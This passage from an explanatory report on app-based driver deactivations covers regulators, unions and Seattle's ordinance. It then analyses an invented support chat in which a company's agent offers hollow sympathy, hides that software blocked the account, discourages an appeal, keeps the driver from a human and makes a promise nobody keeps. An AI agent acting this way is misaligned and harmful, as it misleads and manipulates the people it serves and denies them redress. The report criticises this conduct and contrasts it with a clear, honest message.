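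Data protection authorities could enforce access to transcripts and records in all three areas. Unions also have a role. The Stand reports that Peter Kuel, the president of Drivers Union, calls union representation "the most effective means" of reversing unfair terminations. His union provides such representation, so it has an interest in the claim, but a representative can also spot the same error across dozens of cases.

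Regulators must be able to review the reason for a decision as well as the procedure. Until 31 May 2027, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance*, the city can check only whether a company followed the required steps, such as giving notice and access to records, and not whether it had a permissible reason. A company could therefore pass an inspection after deactivating a driver for a well-documented but impermissible reason, and the driver would have to challenge it without the city's help.

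### One chat, marked

In this invented chat, the Leeds driver with two phones finds the account blocked and asks the agent why. The driver explains that the old phone was at home, asks whether to appeal, and then asks to speak to a person.

| What the agent or company does | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Opens with "I'm so sorry, I know how much driving means to you" and blames "unusual activity" | It gives sympathy in place of a specific reason and evidence |
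| Writes "We've had to pause your account" | It hides that software made the decision and that the agent can't reverse it |
| Leaves out the review and the 30-day deadline | The first message should offer the appeal |
| Answers "Appeals can take weeks, and most drivers find it easier to wait" | It argues against appealing |
| Answers the request for a person with "Staff are very busy, but I'm here for you" | It keeps the driver from someone with authority |
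| Promises "I'll make sure this gets sorted", then does nothing | The company doesn't honour what its agent says |
| Closes the chat after ten minutes of silence and counts it towards the team's bonus | The company rewards closing the dispute |
| Deletes the transcript from the app | The driver can't show it to a union or tribunal |
| Never checks the case, because the driver didn't appeal | The company doesn't audit unappealed decisions |

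The promise to sort it out probably does the most damage. The driver has just given the agent their whole defence and now believes the company is looking into it. If the company had to honour the promise, it would have to treat the driver's message as an appeal filed that night, and the driver would not miss the deadline.

A better first message would be shorter than most apologies:

> I'm sorry, your account is blocked. Our software blocked it on 4 March because two phones were logged in to it from 18:02 to 18:40 on 3 March. The login record is attached. I can't unblock it, but a reviewer can. You can press Appeal by 3 April and add anything that explains the two phones.
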